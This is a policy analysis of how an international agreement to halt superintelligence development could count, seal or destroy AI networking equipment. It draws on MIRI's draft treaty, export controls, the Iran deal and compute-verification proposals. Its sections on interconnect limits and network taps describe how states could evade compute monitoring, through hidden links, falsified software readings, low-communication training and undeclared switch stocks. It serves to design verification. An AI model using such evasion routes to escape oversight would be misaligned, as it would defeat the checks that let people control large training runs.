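An agreement could count NVLink switches almost as reliably as accelerators, and could probably count the large switches that connect racks. Transceivers would be much harder to count, and fibre isn't worth counting. The most detailed published draft does not require states to declare any of this equipment if they keep it apart from their chips. This is a serious gap, because destroying or sealing a state's network would not delay a restart if the state had a second one in an undeclared warehouse.

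### What MIRI's draft covers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 draft, defines "AI hardware" as "all computer hardware for training and running AIs". The list that follows includes chips as well as "networking equipment, power supplies, and cooling equipment".

Most of the draft's duties depend on narrower terms. An "AI chip" is a circuit designed primarily for AI computation, or other hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it. A "covered chip cluster" is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Each state must bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days.

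The state need not declare a warehouse with 4,000 switches and no accelerators, because it contains zero H100-equivalents. But 17 boxed H100s in one warehouse are a covered cluster even if nothing connects them, because it is enough for the chips to be in the same place.

| Duty in the draft | What it applies to | Does it reach a switch or transceiver held apart from chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving equipment to declared facilities | Covered chip clusters | No |
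| Register, updated every 90 days | Chips in covered clusters and their "associated interconnects" | Probably not |
| 14 days' notice of transfers | AI chips | No |
| Certified destruction | AI chips | No |
| Monitoring of production | AI chips and "relevant hardware" | Depends on an annex that nobody has written |
| Limits on sales to non-members | Chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better | The main chip inside, but perhaps not the finished device |
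| Bandwidth limits | Links between chips at declared sites | No |
| Power-off when monitoring fails | AI hardware | In principle, but it is already off |
| Surrender after a violation | AI hardware | Yes |
| Removal before withdrawal | Covered clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" | Perhaps |

The register is the closest the draft comes to counting a network. The draft does not define "associated interconnects", which presumably means the switches and cables attached to the declared chips. A state could disconnect its switches and move them elsewhere before it files its first register. The draft forbids states from splitting up or concealing chips to avoid declaring them, but it has no such rule for networking equipment. After the first register, a sudden fall in the number of interconnects would at least give inspectors a reason to ask where the equipment went.

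The rule on sales to non-members covers some networking parts. Fast switch chips and the signal processors in transceivers count as "advanced computer chips" because they are made with processes well below 28 nanometres, though lasers and fibre do not count. Members can trade these chips with each other without restriction, so the rule would not stop a member from building up a stock.

Networking also helps determine which chips form one cluster. Chips at separate sites count together if the combined bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. MIRI chose this threshold because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. DeepMind has trained a model across regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so inspectors would often have to rely on the second condition, which requires evidence of what the chips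 are doing.

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is meant to make this kind of distributed training harder. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. A group below the limit would need to work with other groups or use slower storage to train a larger model.

### The web version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the MIRI paper and was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same definition of AI hardware, 16-H100 threshold and register of interconnects. Its rule for unverifiable equipment, in *Article VII*, also requires AI hardware to be powered off.

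The differences hardly affect a separate stock of switches:

| | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a covered cluster | Computing capacity | Computing capacity or memory |
| Transfers of AI chips | The international agency must have a chance to observe | The technical body must approve |
| Changes to technical definitions | A majority of a 15-member council can approve them | The United States and China can each veto them |

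Under either text, officials could later propose a wider definition without reopening the whole agreement. Under the paper's rules, however, China or the United States could block a proposal to add equipment that its own companies sell. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change training thresholds, cluster-size limits and research restrictions, but cannot use this power to add new kinds of equipment.

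The notes on production in *If Anyone Builds It* suggest starting with memory, processor chips, packaging, testing and server assembly, but do not list switch assembly or laser factories. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) discusses networking only as something to restrict inside monitored facilities. An annex could cover networking equipment, but it would have to specify which devices count as "relevant hardware".

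### What other proposals control

In their July 2026 review, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose. Five of the proposals, including MIRI's draft, would restrict the bandwidth or delay of links between chips. The review lists these restrictions under preventing violations at known sites.

The review's category for acquiring new capacity does not include networking equipment. The restrictions in that category cover AI chips, other chips, chip production, fabrication equipment and cloud access for non-members, and the monitoring measures include factory inspections, registers of chip locations and financial intelligence. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, but the review has no category for a register of switches.

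Some of the proposals may still mention one, because Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar measures, of which a single proposal contained up to a hundred, and limited their study to AI accelerators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has no mark for bandwidth restrictions in the review, but it mentions data centres that exceed a "networking limit" as a possible violation. It also suggests using customs records to follow "key components" of large computing sites, which could include switches.

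*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an older draft treaty, is narrower. It regulates "advanced hardware", which the version on the Effective Altruism Forum limits to powerful computing chips. One could perhaps argue that a switch qualifies because its main chip helps to build a dangerous system, but the definition is a poor basis for counting finished switches, and it leaves out fibre.

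### How export controls have defined these parts

Export controls provide better-tested definitions, because companies have had years to look for ways around them. The American chip rule of October 2022 is the most relevant. It applied to chips that had both high computing performance and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total.

Nvidia responded with accelerators for China that met only the first condition. The A800 and H800 had about the same computing performance in AI work as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut their NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the US government removed the interconnect condition and relied on total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area. MIRI's measure of an H100-equivalent uses the same formula for total performance.

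The failure shows that when a definition joins two conditions with "and", a designer can escape it by avoiding whichever condition is cheaper to avoid. The 600-gigabyte threshold was precise enough for Nvidia to design a product just below it, so the failure does not show that governments cannot define a fast link. Because the threshold applied to the accelerator's own links, the failure is also not evidence about whether officials could control separate switches.

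A closer precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. Its control list includes equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. A port on a 400-gigabit switch carries 50 gigabytes per second, 25 times as much, so the speed threshold is easy to apply. The term "specially designed" is harder to apply, because a seller can argue that an Ethernet switch is for general use, since banks and cloud companies buy the same model.

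The Wassenaar entry also exempts passive cables, network cards and links inside a computer. The exemption for internal links might cover the NVLink switches in an NVL72, if officials treated the rack as one computer. An AI agreement that copied the entry would have to change this exemption, because those switches are some of the hardest parts to replace. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it would also need to agree to the terms.

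The 2022 American rule also restricted sales based on what the buyer intended to build. It defined a supercomputer by its computing speed within a given volume, and required a licence for many kinds of chips, computers and components if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. An agreement could control networking equipment for AI clusters in the same way, without having to decide whether a model of switch was civilian. But such a rule depends on what the seller knows at the time of sale, so it would do little about a switch that a telecom company bought honestly and the government took five years later.

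Nuclear controls combine lists of equipment with rules about its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material. Supplier countries also control some parts with ordinary industrial uses, such as power supplies that can run at the high frequencies centrifuges need. These controls make buying such parts harder and more conspicuous, but governments do not try to inventory every power supply in the world.

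### Where to set a limit for switches

The simplest rule would cover every switch above a stated total capacity, whatever its maker called it. Suppose the rule covered switches that forward more than 12.8 terabits per second. A state could still buy models with 32 ports at 400 gigabits, which sit exactly at the limit. Connecting 16,384 accelerators at full speed would then take four tiers and:

7 × 16,384 / 32 = 3,584 switches

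The standard design with 64-port switches needs 1,280 switches. In the smaller design, with 32 separate groups of 512 accelerators, the rule would raise the number from 256 to 1,536, because each group would need two tiers instead of one. The state would have to buy three to six times as many switches and do more cabling, but a determined buyer could get around the rule.

A lower limit would close more of this gap but would also cover more ordinary data-centre equipment. A reasonable compromise might be to register each switch above 12.8 terabits per second and require makers to report large orders of smaller ones. Inspectors could then investigate unusual purchases without recording every office switch. The limit would need regular revision as civilian networks became faster.

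### Which parts are easiest to count?

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the parts compare roughly as follows. The NVLink row assumes NVL72 racks, and the other rows assume a standard three-tier network.

| Part | Civilian use | Makers | Serial number | Units | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switch trays | None outside accelerator systems | Nvidia | On each tray | 12,500 | None |
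| InfiniBand switches | Scientific computing, some storage | Nvidia | On each switch | 7,800 with 64 ports | Ethernet switches |
| Ethernet switches | Clouds and most large data centres | Many brands, few chip designers | On each switch | 3,900 with 128 ports | Other brands, or more small switches |
| Transceivers | Clouds and telecom networks | Dozens of companies | In the module's memory | 250,000 on the switches | Slower modules; copper on short links |
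| Fibre | Nearly all long-distance communication | Many companies | None on the fibre itself | 300,000 cables | Other fibre of a suitable type |

*NVLink switches* pass almost every part of this test. Only Nvidia makes them, the switch trays have no use without accelerators, and each rack needs nine trays. Inspectors can therefore check the number of trays against the number of racks. In H100 servers, the NVLink switches are on the same board as the accelerators, so counting the boards also counts the switches.

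*InfiniBand switches* are also easy to count, but counting them alone would achieve little. A state with H100 servers could use Ethernet instead, and presumably would if the agreement controlled only InfiniBand, so it would need one rule for both.

*Ethernet switches* have serial numbers, and large ones are expensive enough that owners normally keep records of them. However, most belong to companies with no part in a breakout. An agreement could intrude less on these companies by counting switch chips instead of finished switches. TSMC makes most of the fastest switch chips, so inspectors could record each one at the packaging plant and ask its designer where it went. This count would also include chips in the unbranded switches that contract manufacturers build for cloud companies. China's domestic chips would need separate inspections.

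*Transceivers* are too small and numerous for the same treatment. A module normally stores its maker, model and serial number in a memory chip, which the switch reads when someone plugs the module in. A site could list all its working modules in minutes, but the list would omit any still in boxes. Sellers of compatible modules also routinely rewrite this memory so that switches will accept their products, and a state could do the same. At roughly 100 grams each, the 250,000 modules for this cluster weigh about 25 tonnes, which one or two lorries could carry.

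An agreement could not usefully limit a country's total stock of *fibre*, because technicians can cut it, join it and fit new connectors, and an existing telephone network contains far more than a cluster needs. An agreement might still record the cables installed at a declared site as evidence of the site's layout.

### How accurate must a count be?

A count is useful only if its error is smaller than the number of switches a state would need to hide, which is about 3,900 for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

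Networks of the same design for all 20.2 million accelerators in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total would contain about 790,000 switches. An inspector with only a world total would need to be accurate to 0.5 percent to detect the hidden 3,900 switches. A national count would be easier because a country with 1.12 million accelerators would have about 44,000 switches in its AI clusters, and the hidden switches would be 9 percent of them. Including the civilian switches that could replace them would make the total larger and the percentage smaller.

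A smaller first cluster makes the task harder. With the newer switches, the internal networks of 16 groups of 1,024 accelerators need only 128 switches in all. That is 0.3 percent of the national total in this example and probably less than the error of any practical count.

#### Declared inventories

States would list their equipment, and inspectors would compare the lists with what they found. Switches suit this method because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, whereas nuclear inspectors have to measure powders and liquids.

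Inspectors would not need to check each one. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and they check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of entries are false, checking 59 switches gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Inspectors would find even a small amount of false reporting by checking a few hundred switches, if they chose the switches themselves and the state had no time to swap in others.

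Lists made in good faith also contain mistakes. One transceiver count in Nvidia's parts list is 12 percent too low, apparently because someone swapped two digits. An inspector would find that error by counting cables. Undeclared equipment is a worse problem because inspectors can't find it by sampling the list.

Outside surveillance would not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Switches in storage use no power and need no special cooling. Inspectors would have to learn about them from sales records, intelligence or somebody who had worked at the storage site.

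#### Factory records

Makers' records could reveal purchases that a state left out of its declaration. No one has published a test of this method for switches or transceivers, but there is some evidence for accelerators. Epoch AI could not trace 22 percent of the world's total to a particular company, partly because makers don't publish everything they know about their customers.

Confidential records would still contain errors, because the first buyer may not be the final one. MIRI's draft estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, or 0.5 to 5 percent of Epoch's world total. The two figures do not count exactly the same chips, but they suggest that even good sales records could give the wrong location for several percent of the equipment.

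Transceiver records are probably worse. At 2025 prices, TrendForce's sales forecast for 2026 implies 40 percent fewer transceivers than its shipment forecast. An inspector would need the makers' own figures to tell which forecast is more accurate.

Discarded parts add another error to the count. At the failure rate Alibaba measured, 3.4 percent of links would fail in five years. If each failure means throwing away one of the link's two modules, 1.7 percent of modules would be discarded. That is about 1.5 million of the 87 million fast modules in TrendForce's figures for 2025 and 2026, enough for six clusters of 100,000 accelerators each. Unless the agreement requires proof of disposal, a state could claim that hidden modules had failed and been scrapped.

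Customs data would be a weak substitute for makers' records. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can avoid leaving an import record by making its chips at home, and the same would apply to switches and modules made in China. The international customs code for switches also covers home routers and some wireless earphones, so inspectors would need detailed invoices to find the relevant shipments.

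#### Ratios at inspected sites

Inspectors who know how many accelerators a site has can calculate how many switches it should contain. The ratio is exact for NVLink switch trays, because an NVL72 rack has one for every eight accelerators, or nine in total. A rack with only eight trays has lost one or has a fault, and the operator should be able to explain which.

The ratio between accelerators and other switches is reliable only if inspectors know the network's layout. The fat-tree formula is only 2 to 4 percent too low for Nvidia's B300 design and Alibaba's network, but Nvidia's plan for NVL72 racks has 44 percent more switches than the formula gives. If inspectors know nothing about the layout, they can only estimate that a site with 16,384 accelerators has between about 340 and 1,280 switches.

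Because of this range, a state could declare spare switches as necessary for permitted work and later move hundreds of them elsewhere without stopping that work. Inspectors could reduce the risk by recording which ports were in use and agreeing on a layout with the operator. Even then, a 4 percent error at a site with 3,900 switches would be 156 switches, more than the 128 needed for the 16 groups described above.

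| Method | Likely error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected inventory | Close to zero for switches on site | Nothing about undeclared stocks |
| Public sales figures | 20 to 40 percent | Unknown owners and conflicting definitions |
| Makers' confidential records | Perhaps 1 to 5 percent | Resale, smuggling and false claims of scrap |
| Ratio to accelerators, known layout | 0 to 4 percent | Only covers inspected sites |
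| Ratio to accelerators, unknown layout | Up to a factor of four | Cannot separate spare from necessary switches |

The range for confidential records is a judgement based on the evidence about smuggling, since nobody outside the companies has tested the records. Using the methods together should reduce the error, because a false declaration would have to agree with both the makers' records and what inspectors found. Together they would probably reveal a missing network for 100,000 accelerators in a country of moderate size, but they could easily miss one for 16,000.

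The records would also have to begin well before the agreement. For accelerators, MIRI proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, but it does not name companies that sell only switches or transceivers. Unless inspectors could see those companies' past sales too, a state could buy a spare network during the negotiations and leave it out of its first declaration.

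## Should networking equipment be left in place, sealed apart or destroyed?

Sealing ordinary switches and transceivers at a separate site is usually better than destroying them. Destroying them costs hundreds of millions of dollars per large cluster and gains only a short delay, because a state can often buy or take others within months. Destruction makes more sense for parts that only one company makes, such as NVLink switch trays. If the accelerators keep running existing models, very slow links between small groups of them can hold back training, but only while inspectors can check the links.

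### Five designs

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Design | Added delay | Cost | Checking | Reversal by consent | Permitted inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fabric with the chips | None | Almost nothing | Easy while the site is off | Quickest | Resumes when power returns |
| Seal it at another site | 0–3 months; 1–7 if a foreign host keeps it | Perhaps $30 million over ten years | Easy for the sealed stock | A few months | Continues inside servers and racks |
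| Destroy only specialised parts | None for H100 servers; months or years for NVL72 racks | Up to $1.2 billion | Easy to witness | Only through the original maker | Slower for large models |
| Destroy all of the scale-out network | 1–7 months | $750–910 million | Easy to witness | The state must buy a new network | Continues inside servers and racks |
| Replace it with slow links | The whole restart takes 2.5–7 months | Small, if the old parts go into storage | Needs permanent inspection | A few months | Continues, with some limits |

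The estimated delays are based on the assumption that factories stay open and that a government can have its own order filled first. None of the designs accounts for a state having a second, undeclared network.

*Leaving the fabric in place* gives the least protection, because a state that expels the inspectors has a complete cluster. *Sealing it elsewhere* is cheap by comparison, at an estimated $30 million. Most of that is a guess at what a guarded warehouse would cost for ten years. Removing 300,000 cables might take 25,000 hours, half the time needed to lay them, which would cost $2.5 million at $100 an hour. A depot in the same country adds little delay to a restart, but it gives other states some warning, because inspectors would see the lorries arrive at least a month before technicians could reconnect everything.

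Networking equipment could be stored in a depot abroad, which would return it if the agreement ended by consent and keep it if one side broke out. A state that broke out would have to wait as long to restart its accelerators as if it had destroyed its network, but the equipment would not be wasted. The switches and modules weigh about 200 tonnes, so two large cargo aircraft could bring them home.

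The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would go further and put whole data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats these countries as convenient locations, when their governments would bargain for their own interests. The objection is weaker for a warehouse of switches, which needs hardly any electricity and gives the host little to bargain over. A small host might still give in to a great power's pressure in a crisis.

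*Destroying only specialised parts* would have no effect on H100 servers, whose NVLink switches are on the same board as the accelerators. For NVL72 racks, it would mean destroying the switch trays and cable cartridges. The $1.2 billion figure comes from the earlier upper limit for the scale-up network's share of a rack's price. The United States could order Nvidia to make new trays, probably within months. China could not, so it might have to use the compute trays as small servers.

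This design would also limit permitted work. The four accelerators in a compute tray together have about 740 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that is enough to hold a model with 400 billion parameters but not one with a trillion.

### What Iran did with its surplus centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined several of these methods. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Iran had nearly 20,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its basic model, and agreed to keep 6,100 and operate only 5,060 of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges before the United States and other powers lifted sanctions in January 2016.

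Iran also had to remove the equipment that connected the surplus centrifuges. At Natanz, its main enrichment plant, this included the pipes for uranium gas, their valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters that drive the centrifuges. At Fordow, a smaller underground plant, the list also included electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and mounting blocks. Iran removed about 2,000 centrifuges from Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

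All this equipment went into one hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to monitor it continuously for 15 years. Iran could take out a stored centrifuge only to replace one that had failed, and inspectors had to confirm the failure first. An AI agreement could use the same rule for switches and transceivers at sites that keep running.

The deal required more permanent measures for a few items. In one small group of centrifuges, Iran had to remove the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. It also destroyed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced weapons-grade plutonium. For 20 years, inspectors were to keep count of rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts, and monitor the machines that made them. In an AI agreement, the closest equivalent would be inspecting how NVLink switches are made.

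The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, and that autumn it reinstalled two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges from storage. It restricted inspections in 2021, and by early 2022 American officials estimated its breakout time at weeks instead of a year. The stored machines only partly explain this, since Iran had also built new centrifuges and accumulated enriched uranium. Still, sealing machines in a hall on Iran's own territory could only give warning of a breakout, not prevent it.

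The comparison with Iran is weakest for ordinary network equipment, because a state that needs Ethernet switches can take them from a cloud company. Pipes for uranium gas have to resist corrosion and fit a particular arrangement of centrifuges, so Iran could not replace them with ordinary water pipes. NVLink trays and cartridges are more like these pipes, because they have no use outside accelerator systems.

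Frequency inverters are a closer parallel to Ethernet switches, because many industries use both. The Iran deal required Iran to store the inverters from its surplus centrifuges, but not to remove similar devices from the rest of its industry. An AI agreement could likewise seal the switches in AI data centres and leave civilian networks alone. This would delay a restart less than storing pipes did under the Iran deal, because the civilian networks would contain so many substitutes.

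### How slow links could allow inference but not training

An interconnect limit is a verified cap on how fast accelerators, or groups of them, may exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into *pods*, small groups of accelerators with fast links inside and very slow links to everything else. This is meant to make a large training run about 100 times slower while still letting each pod answer requests.

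The report's example uses pods of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Sixteen accelerators can read about 5,000 tokens of text per second with this model, so a pod can read about 40,000. Each token takes up at most 17 bits, so the pod needs:

40,000 × 17 = 680,000 bits per second, or 85 kilobytes per second

In ordinary training, a pod would have to send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. This is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much as inference needs.

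A state that wanted to cheat would use a training method that needs less communication. The authors assume that such methods make each exchange of results between pods 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. Slowing this training by a factor of 100 requires a limit of about 131 kilobytes per second. They suggest 125 kilobytes per second (one megabit per second), which is still above the 85 kilobytes per second that inference needs.

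The training assumptions still look reasonable in 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest published training run over the internet, compressed its exchanges 146-fold. With the same compression, an exchange for the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 12 hours at one megabit per second. A pod could do roughly 7,000 training steps in that time, but published methods usually exchange results at least once every 500 steps.

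Faster inference is the more immediate problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 newer accelerators needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for text, 11 times the proposed limit. Images can need several times the limit even on older hardware. Compression could solve the problem for text, since the MIRI authors expect tokens to take less than one bit each on average, and the group of 72 would then need at most 0.7 megabits per second. If governments raised the limit tenfold instead, training would be only about ten times slower under the original assumptions. In practice, newer accelerators would probably slow down more, because they finish each training step sooner and then wait for data.

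The limit would also stop operators from loading models. At one megabit per second, copying the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod takes about 75 days. The MIRI paper therefore suggests allowing a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the model first pass through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the pod is allowed to receive it.

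### What could defeat the limits?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple version of the system and listed its weaknesses. The main ones are:

- The limits might not stop reinforcement learning or LoRA.
- Better distributed training could reduce the gap between training and inference further. The gap is already much smaller for pipeline parallelism than for data parallelism.
- A state can still train a small model inside one pod.
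- Operators might add hidden connections that the system does not measure.
- Software that runs on the operator's own machines can give false readings.

Several of these problems have partial solutions. Smaller pods restrict the training that can happen inside them, and shielding can block hidden radio links. Inspectors could install limits in hardware instead of trusting the operator's software. The prototype detected an attempt to evade it with a basic version of DiLoCo, but it ran on only four accelerators and was not tested against more advanced evasion. The results are evidence that the traffic looks different, but they don't show that the system would work against a determined government.

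Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could set up a software version of this approach in a couple of person-weeks without buying new equipment. It measures only how much data passes, so it reveals little about a company's models or customers. A government could start with voluntary reports and add inspections later.

For breakout, the bigger weakness is that a state can easily remove the limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this partly as a benefit, because governments could restore fast links if large training runs became safe. It also acknowledges that a government could abandon the limits if its priorities changed, as the United States abandoned the Iran deal.

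A running data centre already has power, cooling and working servers, so the state only has to restore the network. If the fast switches are in a depot in the same country, a restart would take about 2.5 to 7 months. That is similar to the 3 to 4 months estimated for a switched-off cluster with its network still in place. If the fast switches are still in the hall, the state only has to change the cabling and test it.

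Even the switches inside the pods could be enough for a training cluster. With 128-port switches, 16,384 accelerators in pods of 128 need 128 switches, one per pod. The earlier design with 16 groups of 1,024 accelerators also uses 128. An agreement that permits pods of this size would therefore rely on inspectors to notice if someone moved the cables.

Making each eight-accelerator server or NVL72 rack its own pod would be safer. All the fast links would then be inside the server or rack, and every fast switch between pods could go into storage. However, some large models would run less efficiently or would not fit in a single server.

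### Why network taps need networking parts

A network tap copies the data passing through a link so that inspectors can check what the accelerators are doing, whereas an interconnect limit controls only the amount of data. Inspectors can therefore use taps to distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one, without requiring operators to slow down or remove the network inside each group of accelerators.

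*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by the MIRI researcher Cankaya, describes how this could work without revealing company secrets. A glass splitter copies the light in a fibre, and a small device turns the copied data into hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints. Only the hashes leave the building. Inspectors later choose some of them at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into an isolated checking system. That system repeats the computation and reports whether it was what the operator claimed.

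The design uses existing parts, including transceivers, splitters and devices that let data through in only one direction. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-accelerator servers. If tapping each server's outside link took four transceivers, which is a guess, the cluster would need 50,000, a fifth of the 250,000 modules on its switches.

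An agreement that destroyed every transceiver or closed all the factories would therefore make its own verification harder. Reusing modules from the old network might not work either, because Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust each other's chips. China and the United States would each need parts they trusted. Finished modules would be the hardest for the United States to obtain, and signal processors the hardest for China.

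Taps do not delay a breakout, because if a state expels the inspectors, its cluster still has a complete network and can start training at once. Cankaya also doubts that tamper-evident seals alone can stop a capable state, so both taps and sealed depots would need cameras or guards.

### The case for keeping a reserve

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, assumes that an agreement may fail and aims to make failure less dangerous. In the scenario, the United States and China move their chips to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. If the agreement collapses, they destroy these data centres. Each side then returns to a reserve in "cold storage", which the other side does not threaten.

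The summary *Introducing Plan A* explains why it is necessary to plan for an AI agreement failing. The START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal lasted barely two years. One of the scenario's authors estimates a 50 percent chance that an AI agreement would collapse or weaken substantially within ten years.

A reserve makes it easier for countries to join the agreement, because each knows what it will have if the others leave. It may also make them less tempted to hide chips or seize a rival's data centres. The reserves would preserve the balance between countries from before the deal. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scenario, the United States would hold 80 percent, China 8 percent and the rest of the world 12 percent.

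Forethought argues that these shares could undermine the plan. By 2040, the United States would have 35 percent of the active computing power and China 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one. If both sides destroyed their active data centres, the ratio would return to ten to one. China would therefore have a strong reason not to go through with this, even if the United States had broken the agreement. Either country would also have to accept immediate economic losses to avoid a danger that its leaders might doubt.

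Storing the switches separately would delay restarting the reserve by up to three months for both countries, without changing the balance between them. Neither could then use its reserve for a sudden breakout. Forethought fears that AI systems with much more computing power could improve themselves to a dangerous level in weeks or even a day, much less than three months. But separate storage would delay only the reserve. The active data centres would keep their fast networks, because Plan A permits training there.

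### The case for dismantling the supply chain

People who want to dismantle the supply chain also expect agreements to fail, but they see that as a reason to destroy the chips, the factories and the machines inside them. A state with chips in storage could be training again within months, but it would need years if governments had destroyed all three.

The supply chain is narrow enough to make this conceivable. Besides TSMC, it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for lenses and mirrors. Inspectors could watch these companies without monitoring everyone who uses a computer. Supporters also argue that waiting makes the job harder, because chips spread to more places and better algorithms need fewer of them. Governments could buy out the owners to reduce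 their opposition.

Forethought leans towards first stopping the growth of computing power, though it does not recommend dismantling. Governments can build more chips later if they find that doing so would be safe, but if they build the chips first and regret it, they will have to persuade the owners to destroy something extremely valuable.

Hidden chips are a serious problem for dismantling. *Introducing Plan A* reports the scenario's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the world's roughly 20 million accelerators would be about 300,000. A secret cluster of this size gives its owner a limited advantage while other countries have millions of accelerators running, but it could be the largest in the world if they have destroyed theirs. Destroying declared network equipment would not solve this, because the owner could take the roughly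 12,000 switches and 750,000 modules from civilian networks.

Dismantling would also cost far more than the AI chips are worth. Chip factories supply telecom networks, cloud services and scientific computing, so supporters seem optimistic when they say that losing about a decade of progress in chips would matter little for phones and laptops. Governments would also lose the option of using more computing power for safety research, which is central to Plan A.

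None of this justifies dismantling the industries that make lasers and network switches. Telephone and internet companies need these products, and a state without advanced accelerators gains little from a fast network. Ending AI chip production would restrict a breakout more directly.

### Does destroying chips buy more delay per dollar?

It probably does, but only if the agreement also stops the production of new ones. At the price of xAI's Colossus, 100,000 accelerators with their servers and network cost $3.5 billion. If a three-tier network makes up $750 million of this, the rest costs $2.75 billion. Dividing each cost by the delay gives:

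| What the state has to replace | Value destroyed | Added delay | Cost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with factories open | $750 million | 1–7 months | $107–750 million |
| Network, with factories closed and no civilian equipment | $750 million | 14–31 months | $24–54 million |
| Accelerators and servers, with factories open | $2.75 billion | Perhaps 4–10 months | $275–690 million |
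| Accelerators and servers, with chip factories closed | $2.75 billion | 24–48 months | $57–115 million |

If chip factories are open, destroying the chips costs about the same per month of delay as destroying the network. The estimate for chips assumes that a friendly government could get new ones in 6 to 12 months, compared with two months to bring stored ones back. If the factories are closed, the delay is at least the two to four years that TSMC needs to build a new one, though a state that could reopen an old factory might be faster.

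The second row, which looks like the best value, leaves out most of the cost. The agreement would also have to remove civilian equipment that the state could use instead. By TrendForce's figures, customers will have spent about $42 billion on transceivers for AI over 2025 and 2026. Many of these modules would still be useful in ordinary data centres, and removing them would disrupt services unrelated to training AI.

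The fourth row leaves out the cost of closing the chip factories, which would far exceed the value of one cluster. But closing them would delay every state that needed new accelerators, so charging the whole cost to a single cluster makes little sense.

Sealing the network is cheaper than any of these. If it costs $30 million and adds three months of delay, each month costs $10 million. The delay is short, though, and spending more on the depot would not lengthen it much.

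Destroying chips also ends any inference they could have done. If the agreement permits inference, sealing the network between servers or racks loses much less useful work. If the agreement prohibits both training and inference and closes the chip factories, destroying the chips causes a longer delay than sealing the network. Destroying the network as well would usually add no further delay, because the state could replace it while waiting for new accelerators.
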